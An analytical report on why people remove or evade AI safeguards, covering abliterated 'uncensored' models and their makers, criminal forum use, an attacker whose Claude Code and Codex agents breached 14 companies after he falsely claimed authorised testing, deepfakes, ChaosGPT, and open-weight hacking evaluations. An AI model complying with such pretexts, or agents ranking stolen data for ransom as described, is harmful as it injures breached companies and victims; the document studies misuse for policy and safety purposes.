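More ordinary explanations are possible. Experienced makers may have switched to Heretic and raised the average, as would a few very active Heretic accounts, such as MuXodious. Someone who tried retraining once and then took up Heretic might be counted as having given up on retraining. Making a fifth model with Heretic also shows much less commitment than making a second by hand, so "persistence" may be too strong a word. 10a Labs could count only published models, so it would miss anyone who altered a model just for private use, and someone who made ten but uploaded one would seem to have lost interest early.

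Even so, the result suggests that we can't count on curious people to drift away on their own. About half still did, but many more people had started, and the other half kept going.

### What the makers say they want

Researchers seem not to have interviewed the makers of uncensored models the way Gordon interviewed virus writers, so the evidence on their motives comes mainly from a few prominent people who have explained themselves publicly. One is Eric Hartford, who makes Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models. Hartford's May 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*, argues that people from different cultures and political camps should have models that suit them, instead of sharing OpenAI's values. Hartford also objects that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, or erotic role-play. The essay adds that wanting to know how a bomb works is very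 different from building one, and that the owner of a computer should decide what it does.

Hartford then sums up the case as "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". Composability means starting from a model with no built-in values so people can add their own. "The lulz" is internet slang for laughs, often at somebody else's expense. One reader doubted the loftier reasons and commented, "we know you just wanna erp" (erotic role-play).

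The argument about curiosity is a sound defence of the person who asks the question but a weaker defence of publishing the model, because a publisher can't know who will ask. Hartford answers that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. Virus writers said much the same about people who downloaded their viruses. Hartford later published the chatbot's reply to the essay in a post titled *GPT-4's rebuttal to uncensored models*. The reply began with the risk of misuse. Hartford granted that both sides had a point, but added that "my argument is stronger and, of course, correct".

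Weidmann's stated reason is political too, and Heretic's website invites people to "take control of the most important technology of our time". The project is also quite playful, which doesn't make its politics insincere. When Meta sent it a legal notice, the project took down its altered Llama models and announced, in a statement from its "Chief Heretic", that it was "recanting", according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*. A version of the software on GitHub's *heretic* page is now also meant to reduce flattery and clichéd writing, which suggests that some users are annoyed by more than refusals and want to adjust models generally.

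Others give practical reasons. Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, called refusals "crucial for preventing misuse" but complained that they make a model less flexible. weightless' *Abliteration without the weights* is aimed at computer security teams that have to examine malicious code and can't have a model refuse in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face had this problem when an OpenAI model broke into it, so the need is real, although anyone writing a page to attract users will naturally stress the most respectable need.

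### How well do these reasons fit what people do?

Ownership explains why someone would alter a model for private use, but not why they would upload it, let alone why one account would upload 192. Nobody needs altered versions of 72 model families to control what their own computer does. Prolific makers must be getting something else out of it, such as the pleasure of completing a collection, the satisfaction of being useful, or an audience.

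People who remove safeguards can easily find an audience. Labonne's article had more than 900 upvotes. Hugging Face displays each model's download count beside its maker's name, so the count works as a public score. Heretic has an official group there, which people join by contributing, and membership gives them status and belonging. One model in the group has a name that advertises criminal computing. The name may well be a joke, but a criminal looking for a suitable model would read it as a recommendation.

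Amusement also shows up among users. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a discussion on Hugging Face, somebody complained about an uncensored model and got mostly mockery. "This model scratched my car's paint and stole apples from my yard," one person wrote. Others praised the model's honesty or cheered for freedom. One user complained that it still refused requests. The original complaint gave the others something to laugh at, so public disapproval may have made the model more fun to use.

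Some of this work is now paid. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm supported Hartford's work in 2023. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, later commissioned a new version of Dolphin from its creator, and redistributors made 73 copies of it without being paid. In September 2026, heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* described a start-up that sells models with their refusals removed. Virus writing also went from a hobby to a trade, but the first buyers of viruses were criminals, whereas makers of uncensored models can earn a living by selling them openly to novelists and security teams.

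We can learn little from this about the typical maker. The people who write essays are unusually committed, and they know that critics, customers and possible funders will read their work. Most of the 61% who published only one model have given no explanation.

### What people build with uncensored models

Researchers can't see what people do with a model on a private computer, but programmers often publish the software they build around one. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, recommended one, or chose one by default. Of these, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were computer security tools, and another 16% were software for processing documents. Sexual role-play or stories were the purpose of 92, about 6%. That is surprisingly few, given how often jailbreakers want sexual content, but someone who wants a private erotic chat can use a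 general-purpose chatbot and doesn't need to publish anything.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. An AI classifier made these judgements and no human checked its accuracy, so the true share may be higher or lower. If only 10% of the applications were malicious, a classifier that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in six of the rest would have reported 25%. The classifier could also have missed malicious tools with innocent descriptions. Sokhansanj checked 300 of GPT-5's judgements of models' answers by hand and agreed with nearly all of them, but judging whether a model has answered a question is easier than judging what a programmer intended.

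The definition of "malicious" was also broad. It covered hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include a chatbot built to be obscene. The collection contained 257 security tools and nine dedicated malware generators. Even if all of these were counted as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 in that category must have been something else.

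The other 75% were labelled "ambiguous", meaning that the software could serve honest or harmful purposes. There was no category for harmless software. Many programmers may have chosen a model without safeguards for convenience, though 10a Labs argues that the choice is deliberate. Dolphin alone powers 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers it ready to install. Someone building a tool to summarise documents might pick Dolphin because it is free and easy to set up.

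The timing supports this. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic and coincided with improvements to Ollama, so a lack of uncensored models evidently had not been holding these programmers back. Their instructions mention Ollama three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face. For people who build applications, ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of available models, much as virus-making kits mattered more to Jan de Wit than the thousands of viruses he had collected.

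Few of these applications look popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average. The role-play and story projects averaged fewer than four. A hacking assistant built on Dolphin had 201, so some openly malicious tools attracted more interest than most of the applications. Stars don't measure use, though, and a tool's description doesn't prove that it works. Some of the tools with the most alarming names may do little more than tell an ordinary uncensored chatbot to talk like a criminal. GitHub data can't show whether criminals get real help from such tools.

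### Side effects of removing refusals

People who download an abliterated model generally expect the original model minus its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with a task unrelated to refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read the same reports and debate about a company, and bet on whether its shares would rise or fall over the coming week. The outcomes of such bets are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect a change in inclination rather than skill.

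The experiment used Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the abliterated version of each that huihui-ai had published. The models made 21,600 decisions about 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks. The originals never refused in this task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove, and any change in the decisions had to be a side effect.

The abliterated Gemma bet on a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. But on a confidence scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's average fell by 0.008 while Qwen's rose by 0.109. If abliteration simply made models less inhibited, both averages should have risen. Neither version of either model could predict the market.

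The optimism result is fairly solid, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. A second prediction, about low confidence, failed. The finding about words of doubt is more tentative, because Fafuła chose the words only after running the experiment. Fafuła also discarded and re-collected one complete set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. In an earlier pilot, a striking effect disappeared once both models ran in the same format. Some of the odd behaviour that users notice in uncensored models may therefore come from careless packaging.

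All the altered models came from one maker, and the experiment covered one kind of decision, so other models could change in other ways or hardly at all. This uncertainty is a problem for people who let an uncensored model act for them. A security team or a criminal might choose one to avoid refusals and also get a model that judges risks differently. They probably wouldn't notice unless they ran the original alongside it.

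## Who puts these models to harmful use?

Criminals' discussions of their tools are better evidence of whether AI helps them than the software on GitHub. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums and chat channels. Their search for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "model" and "prompt" found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

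Such a broad search also catches threads that have nothing to do with AI, so the total overstates hackers' interest. The researchers read about 3,200 of the threads closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover the range of subjects, and 2,603 that an AI model picked as likely to be about programming with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were an important check because those the AI model picked made programming with AI look much more common than it was.

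### What hackers say about AI

Novice hackers gained little from AI. Hackers who could already program said it saved them time, as it does for programmers in ordinary jobs. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Novices could do neither, and they got more use from ready-made scripts that other hackers sell or give away. Most cybercrime already relied on such scripts, so few criminals needed a tool that made programming easier.

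Beginners were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Many asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots helped beginners learn to hack or write working tools. The apparent developers of one such service admitted in 2024 that it ran on GPT-J, an old open-weight model, and that anyone could do as well with a jailbroken ChatGPT.

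The long threads about Dark AI seem to have been mainly a shared pastime, in which curiosity and a wish to belong led many people to talk a lot but commit little crime. Newcomers wanted to get to know other hackers as well as learn from them, and a chatbot could only help with the learning. Some members were annoyed when forum owners added chatbots, and one complained that people came there to talk to humans.

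Safeguards on hosted models also hindered forum users. From late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models running offline, where a jailbreak keeps working. But they found these models slower and much less capable, and running them required powerful hardware. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards can limit misuse even when people can get around them, because the extra effort makes schemes harder to run on a large scale.

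The complaint about open-weight models may not stay true for long. The best ones are now months behind the best hosted models in hacking ability, although many people's computers can't run them. Someone who tried a small model at home in 2024 would have had a much worse experience than someone who rents a powerful server today to run one of the best.

AI was more useful to people with dull ways of making money. Forum members used it to fill junk websites that earn advertising revenue, to run fake social media accounts, and to write to the victims of romance scams, though some romance scammers complained that they were now losing lonely people to chatbots. The schemes still took a lot of work, and the profits were often small, sometimes a few hundred dollars a week.

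The researchers later extended the search to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. Starting in January 2026, many more forum members used Claude to write ordinary code for their illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

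Forum posts are limited evidence. Anyone can join these forums, so their posts reveal little about professional gangs and invitation-only groups, and a hacker who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had transformed hacking, people would be selling tools and tutorials based on it, as they did with earlier methods. This is a good argument about methods that people can sell, but it is weaker for someone who can ask an AI model to break into a company without needing a forum.

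### An amateur with AI agents

In June 2026, the security research group OALABS described one such person. He had broken into a server and was using it to attack other computers. The server's owner noticed, copied his files and passed them to the researchers. The files included records of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, AI agents that can run commands and work through a task by themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the records documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

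The attacker gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. He usually got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Claude blocked him only nine times and Codex once, and he could usually rephrase the request and carry on. He also asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name. The researchers believe he was a young man in Ethiopia.

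He does not seem to have been a complete beginner. He had several stolen copies of Claude, including one taken from a software developer's server, so he or his agents already knew how to break into other people's computers. But he clearly relied on the agents for most of the technical work.

The amateur hacker who used Claude and OpenAI agents to hack 14 companies wanted money. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he had Claude estimate how much ransom the stolen data might fetch, and that Claude ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". He eventually got a list of suggestions that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, reports that he tried and failed to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency. The logs are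 better evidence of motive than most interviews, since he presumably didn't expect anyone to read them.

This case partly contradicts the forum study. An amateur got into 14 companies, much more than the novices on the forums managed. The difference may be that he used agents, which forum members rarely discussed. Agents do the work themselves instead of explaining it to someone who may not understand. But nothing in the records shows that he earned anything. Turning stolen data into cash had not become easy for him the way breaking in had, and forum members had much the same trouble selling what they made with AI.

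He also did not need an open-weight model. The hosted models he used were at least a generation old, and OALABS thought that less restrictive ones, such as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, could probably have done the same work. If so, stricter safeguards on Claude might only have made him switch. The owner of the hijacked server, not an AI company, exposed him.

Other recovered records suggest that skill still matters. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, examined files that hackers had accidentally left exposed. One person with little grasp of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool. Skilled hackers got much more sophisticated results, while beginners ended up with programs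 they could barely improve or repair.

Hackers of all skill levels in the Talos research used mostly hosted models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). However, Talos worked partly from logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so it was bound to find many users of hosted models. At least one hacker switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version, which completed it.

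Cisco Talos also found that safeguards offered little protection, because hackers often only had to say they had permission. The forum users who complained about safeguards may have wanted a jailbreak that would work for any request, which is harder to achieve than passing off one attack as a security test. Talos also had the records of people who kept going, so it would have learned less about those who gave up after a refusal.

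AI companies can see more of what their users do, but they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected government spies, criminals seeking money, spyware companies, state propagandists and individuals with political aims. One hacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, while also extorting them.

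People who hack for fun don't appear in that list, but Anthropic selected its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It would probably have left out a bored student who spent an evening trying to break into a school's website. The cases are good evidence that money, espionage and politics motivate many of the most serious attacks, but they are little help in estimating how many people try something smaller out of curiosity.

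### What criminals do with uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* started with the models and then looked for the people using them. Its count of 11,598 uncensored models includes some that never had safeguards to remove, such as an early version of Mistral 7B with more than 19 million downloads. About three-quarters of the models counted were compressed copies. Many people who downloaded these models may just have wanted a free model to build on, so download counts are a poor measure of demand for criminal tools.

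The researchers then searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users were teaching newcomers to use the models for crime, with scripts and detailed instructions for building their own versions of WormGPT and a similar paid service, FraudGPT. However, 32 listings is not many, and the instructions don't show that anyone followed them successfully.

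Of 52 websites that the researchers traced to uncensored open-weight models, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Only 14 of these (6%) were designed for purposes they considered malicious, and all 14 were for role-play or stories.

That 6% is much lower than the 25% that 10a Labs reported. Two security professionals checked the 229 applications by hand, whereas 10a Labs used an AI classifier, so the lower figure may better reflect what programmers intended. But the two groups searched at different times and in different ways. Even the 6% may overstate criminal use, since a story about consenting adults is legal in most places.

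One role-play service, Muah.AI, reportedly hosted prompts for role-play about child sexual abuse. It had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month for membership. The service banned such prompts and had started to remove them, but people found ways around the rules.

The company behind a service like this wants money, and most of its customers presumably want sexual gratification. The five motives for breaking things for fun don't include sexual gratification, so the research on virus writers is little help in predicting how many people will use a model this way.

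### Sexual deepfakes

The best-documented harm from open-weight models has come from pictures, including sexual deepfakes. A sexual deepfake is a fake image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to be naked or having sex. Anyone can retrain an open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, to produce pictures of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of these retrained models available for download, mostly on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022.

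The researchers analysed more than 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many of the models seemed designed to make sexual images, and each could produce an unlimited number. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a 404 Media article cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. It also says that schools have found pupils using "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates, mostly girls, into fake nudes.

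For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australian adults who had made sexual deepfakes and fifteen who had been victims. The makers, eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, described three motives: curiosity, a wish to hurt someone, and approval from friends. Four victims described a fourth motive, money, because someone had threatened to share fake images of them unless they paid.

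The curious makers sound a lot like hobbyist hackers. "You just want to see what's possible," said one, who described a buzz from being able to make such an image. This motive was especially common among people over 35, who had grown up without the technology. Several were surprised at how easy the images were to make. One had found a website through Google and uploaded a picture.

Others did it to make their friends laugh. One man made fake sexual images of male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Another said his friends had been in awe and asked how he had made the pictures, the kind of admiration a virus writer might get for clever code. Those who wanted revenge mostly targeted former partners. One man sent fake images of a woman he had been involved with to their workplace WhatsApp groups and to a group that included her adult daughter.

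Curiosity was seldom the only motive. All ten makers had shared their images, which they didn't need to do just to see whether the software worked. Seven had also shared real sexual images of people without consent. These seven had evidently been willing to humiliate people before AI made it easier, so past behaviour may predict this kind of abuse better than curiosity about technology does.

Deepfake makers also tended to deny that they had done any harm. Some said it was only a joke, or that the victim deserved it. Some virus writers thought about harm in a similarly narrow way. But most deepfake makers knew whom they were humiliating, while the virus writers rarely knew who would catch the virus.

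Ten volunteers are too few to show how common each motive is, and Flynn and colleagues didn't count how many people gave each one. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a larger survey by Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Overall, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake without consent. The rate was 2.6% in the United States and 6.1% in Britain.

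People most often said they had made the images to experiment with the technology or to show off. The most common reason for sharing them was "for fun/as a joke". Only 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the victim's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they wanted money.

Respondents may have understated their malice, since a bad joke is easier to admit to than a plan to ruin somebody's life. Victims in the Australian interviews were more likely to describe a wish to control or humiliate them. In the larger survey, the most common targets were current and former sexual partners, which makes some of the claims of joking hard to believe. But even if half of the people who said they were joking lied, amusement would still be an important motive.

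The survey also found that people shared fake images of men more often than of women, although nearly all the downloadable models depicted women. Groups of men playing jokes on each other could explain part of the difference. The models on Civitai were more likely to depict celebrities and influencers, and people may have used them mostly for private sexual purposes.

None of this shows how much of the abuse depends on open-weight models. The makers in the Australian study mostly used websites and apps, and may not have known what software these ran on. Hosted models can enable similar damage when their safeguards are weak. In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people.

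Hughes and colleagues think safeguards do make a difference here. They found a 2023 forum advert offering fake nudes for $1 each, or 90 for $75, and argue that nobody would pay if making them were effortless. Such low prices are hardly a serious obstacle, but a buyer still has to find a seller and pay, which some people acting on a whim wouldn't bother to do.

### Stunts

A few people misuse AI mainly to get attention. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI, retrained the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He called the result GPT-4chan, had it post thousands of messages on the board, and made a video about it. In 2023 someone set up ChaosGPT, an agent that used OpenAI's hosted models, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons online and posted threats on Twitter, but it harmed nobody.

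HitlerGPT is a more recent example. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes how the maker retrained a very small open-weight model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters, and published the application on GitHub. In tests, it produced hateful replies to prompts that other models largely refused. The maker might have wanted to shock people, or been interested in having a model imitate a historical figure.

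Stunts are easier to deal with than most misuse, because the people behind them want to be noticed. The danger is that stunts leave behind something others can use. Kilcher put GPT-4chan on Hugging Face, which later blocked access to it, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it.

### Which motives go with which harms

The evidence suggests that the motives for misuse depend heavily on the kind of harm.

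| Harm | Main motives | Were open-weight models necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious hacking and extortion | Money, espionage, politics | No, most known cases used hosted models |
| Fraud and spam | Money | No |
| Abusive sexual role-play | Sexual gratification for users, money for sellers | Often used, because hosted models may refuse |
| Sexual deepfakes | Curiosity, status and amusement, with revenge and money less common | Often used, but hosted models can also make them |
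| Stunts | Attention | Sometimes |

The second column is most reliable for deepfakes, because researchers have surveyed the people who make them. For hacking, we mostly know about people who got caught or left their files exposed. Someone who used an uncensored model at home, for whatever reason, would be less likely to appear in these studies.

Effort probably explains much of the difference between hacking and deepfakes. To profit from hacking, a person has to break in, find something valuable and turn it into money, and people who started for fun can lose interest along the way. A deepfake takes minutes to make, and showing it to people both gets the maker a laugh or admiration and hurts the victim. If AI agents make hacking as quick, more people may do it for fun.

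## Would people with these motives misuse capabilities that could kill many?

People who hack or make deepfakes for fun have mostly wasted their victims' time, lost them money or humiliated them. Some capabilities could do far more harm, for example by helping someone spread a disease or shut down hospitals. One could argue that people who act for fun would leave these capabilities alone, because they want an audience and few audiences admire a mass murderer, and because they avoid hurting people they can picture and stop when the stakes rise.

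Many people with these motives want an audience. Skrenta taunted his friends, and all ten of the Australian deepfake makers shared their pictures. Someone who started an epidemic would probably go to prison if they boasted about it. But people also destroy things when they have nobody to impress. Players in the money-burning games usually destroyed more when their victims couldn't tell who had done it. A person can also impress friends by publishing a dangerous tool and leaving others to use it.

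The claim about victims also has some support, since a confrontation with a victim helped turn Gordon's college student against computer viruses. But the victims of an epidemic would mostly be strangers, as those of computer viruses were. Deepfake makers weaken the argument more, because most of them knew their victims.

Whether people stop when the stakes rise depends partly on what they enjoy. Danger may put off someone who is merely curious, but Lyng's skydivers looked for harder jumps once the old ones became routine. People may also fail to notice that the stakes have risen. Morris, for example, expected his worm to pass almost unnoticed. Experts make such mistakes too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it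 yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### The radioactive Boy Scout

Curiosity can lead people to do dangerous things without any malice. In the mid-1990s, David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, tried to build a nuclear reactor at home, as Silverstein (1998) reported in *Harper's Magazine*. Hahn had learned chemistry from a children's book and earned a Boy Scout badge in atomic energy. He got information from the government and industry experts by posing as a physics professor, according to the publisher's description of Silverstein's later book, *The Radioactive Boy Scout*. His crude device gave off so much radiation that the US Environmental Protection Agency buried his laboratory at a radioactive dump in Utah.

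Hahn doesn't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Scientific American's *Book review* suggests that he still believed the dangers were minor after accidents had repeatedly sent him to the local emergency room. His injuries hadn't convinced him that the stakes had risen, so he didn't stop. He didn't grow out of it either. In 2007 police arrested him for stealing household devices, allegedly to get at the traces of radioactive material inside, according to Boing Boing's *Radioactive Boy Scout original article now online* (2007).

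The publisher also says that the project put 40,000 people at risk, but publishers tend to exaggerate, and the figure doesn't count people who were actually harmed. Hahn never had a working reactor because what he needed was too hard to get. That difficulty probably protected his neighbours more than his own caution did. A curious person might not face the same obstacle with a more dangerous technology that is easier to get.

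### The apocalyptic residual

Even if the reassuring argument were right about nearly everyone who acts for fun, a few people would still be exceptions. Bostrom's paper is about what happens when such people can do enormous damage. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. Most people would never destroy a city with one, but there is some small chance that any randomly chosen person would. Among billions of people, he thinks, hundreds would each destroy at least one city. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion and delusion, "or perhaps even just to see what would happen". That last reason is curiosity, though he seems to regard it as one of the less likely ones.

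Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people is about 8,000. He has no data behind the one-in-a-million figure, and he leaves open the broader hypothesis that some future technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing or global governance became far stronger.

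The number of these people needed to cause a global catastrophe depends on how easy the technology is to use and how destructive it is. In one of Bostrom's examples, five moderately skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough, and he expects one would succeed within a few years.

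### The historical record

People have tried to use diseases as weapons, so we can compare Bostrom's argument with what happened. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) describes a dispute between analysts who thought a mass-casualty attack was only a matter of time and others who appealed to the empirical record. To inform this dispute, Carus catalogued every case he could find in public sources since 1900 where a criminal or terrorist used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent.

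Carus acknowledged that the catalogue is incomplete, and a failed attack that nobody noticed would leave little trace. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) also found that some supposed uses in the wider record never took place or rest on poor evidence.

Governments have done most of the killing with biological weapons. Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* attributes several tens of thousands of deaths in the last century to biological warfare, mainly to Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* dates the most significant use to 1900–1945, when states first set up weapons programmes, although some criminals also used biological agents then.

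Private attackers have killed far fewer people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. Nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It used a chemical weapon to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

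None of these attackers seems to have acted for fun, which supports the reassuring argument. But the cases show that the apocalyptic residual exists. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, and would probably have used them. Private attackers have killed few people with disease, partly because those who wanted to usually lacked the necessary skill, and skilled people very seldom shared their aim.

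### The arithmetic of rare events

A simple formula shows what could happen if skill became less of an obstacle:

*expected events = people with access × share who try × share of attempts that succeed*

"Access" means having everything the attack requires, including materials, and an "event" is a successful attack. The values in the table are invented, except for the share who try in the first three rows, which is Bostrom's one in a million applied to a single year.

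| Situation | People with access | Share who try each year | Share who succeed | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| Wide access | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Wide access and better help | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| As above, with far fewer people trying | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

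In this example, the people with wide access are no more malicious than the specialists, but there are a thousand times as many of them, so an event expected once in a thousand years would be expected every year. Even if the share who try then fell by nine-tenths, we would still expect one event every two years if better help made each attempt five times as likely to succeed.

Severity matters just as much. Five events a year would kill 50 people if each killed ten, but 5 million if each killed a million. The same tiny share of people could therefore cause a minor police problem with one technology and a catastrophe with another.

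The formula can also cover accidents caused by curious people like Hahn. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 10 million people with access experiments out of curiosity, and that one in 10,000 of those experimenters causes a disaster by mistake each year. That would mean 10,000 experimenters and one disaster a year, as many disasters as the malicious people cause in the second row.

We can't estimate from research on virus writers what share of them would try to kill many people. Gordon heard from about sixty people in virus-writing circles. Even if none of them would attempt mass murder, the share among similar people could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the share was below one in a million, a researcher would need to study about 3 million people and find no one who would try. The in-the-wild ratio doesn't help either, because it measures which viruses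 spread. Hardly any virus writer had the means to kill thousands of people with a virus, so we can't learn much from them about how people who had that power would use it.

The record of real attacks has a similar weakness. Suppose that over a century it showed one successful attack every 20 years, and that half of attempts succeed. That could be because 1,000 people had access and one in 10,000 of them tried each year, or because 100,000 had access and one in a million tried. If 10 million people then gained access, we should expect 500 successful attacks a year in the first case and five in the second.

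The numbers in the formula also affect each other. Easier tools may tempt people who otherwise would never have made the effort, as the surge in uncensored models after Heretic's release suggests. Bostrom adds that one attack could give other people the idea. But people who want to kill thousands may be unusually bad at careful, patient work, which would keep their success rate low.

In a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković proposes reducing the residual by deradicalising people. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk of civilisation-wide disaster by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know, even to within several powers of ten, how many attackers such a disaster would take. If one were enough and we expected 20 successful attackers, halving that number would leave disaster almost certain. If we expected only 0.2, halving it would reduce the chance of at least one from 18% to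 about 10%. Deradicalisation is therefore most useful while few people have access to the capabilities.

### What open-weight models can do now

Open-weight models could give more people access to a dangerous capability and increase the share who succeed. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the worst case by retraining one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and added little in biology to what other open-weight models could do. That was useful evidence about one model, but developers have since released much more capable ones.

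Hacking is the best-measured area. The four-to-seven-month lag mentioned earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier. The institute also tested it on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, against a simulated company network. It got as far as a hosted model nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder.

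The best hosted models still had a clear lead that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government AI testing centre, gave models known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scored how far they got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment (2026) found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. But neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed an attack on the browser software, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

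Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September, GLM-5.2's open-weight successor could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Using simple techniques, the researchers also got past the GLM model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous.

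But independent tests support them on capability. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

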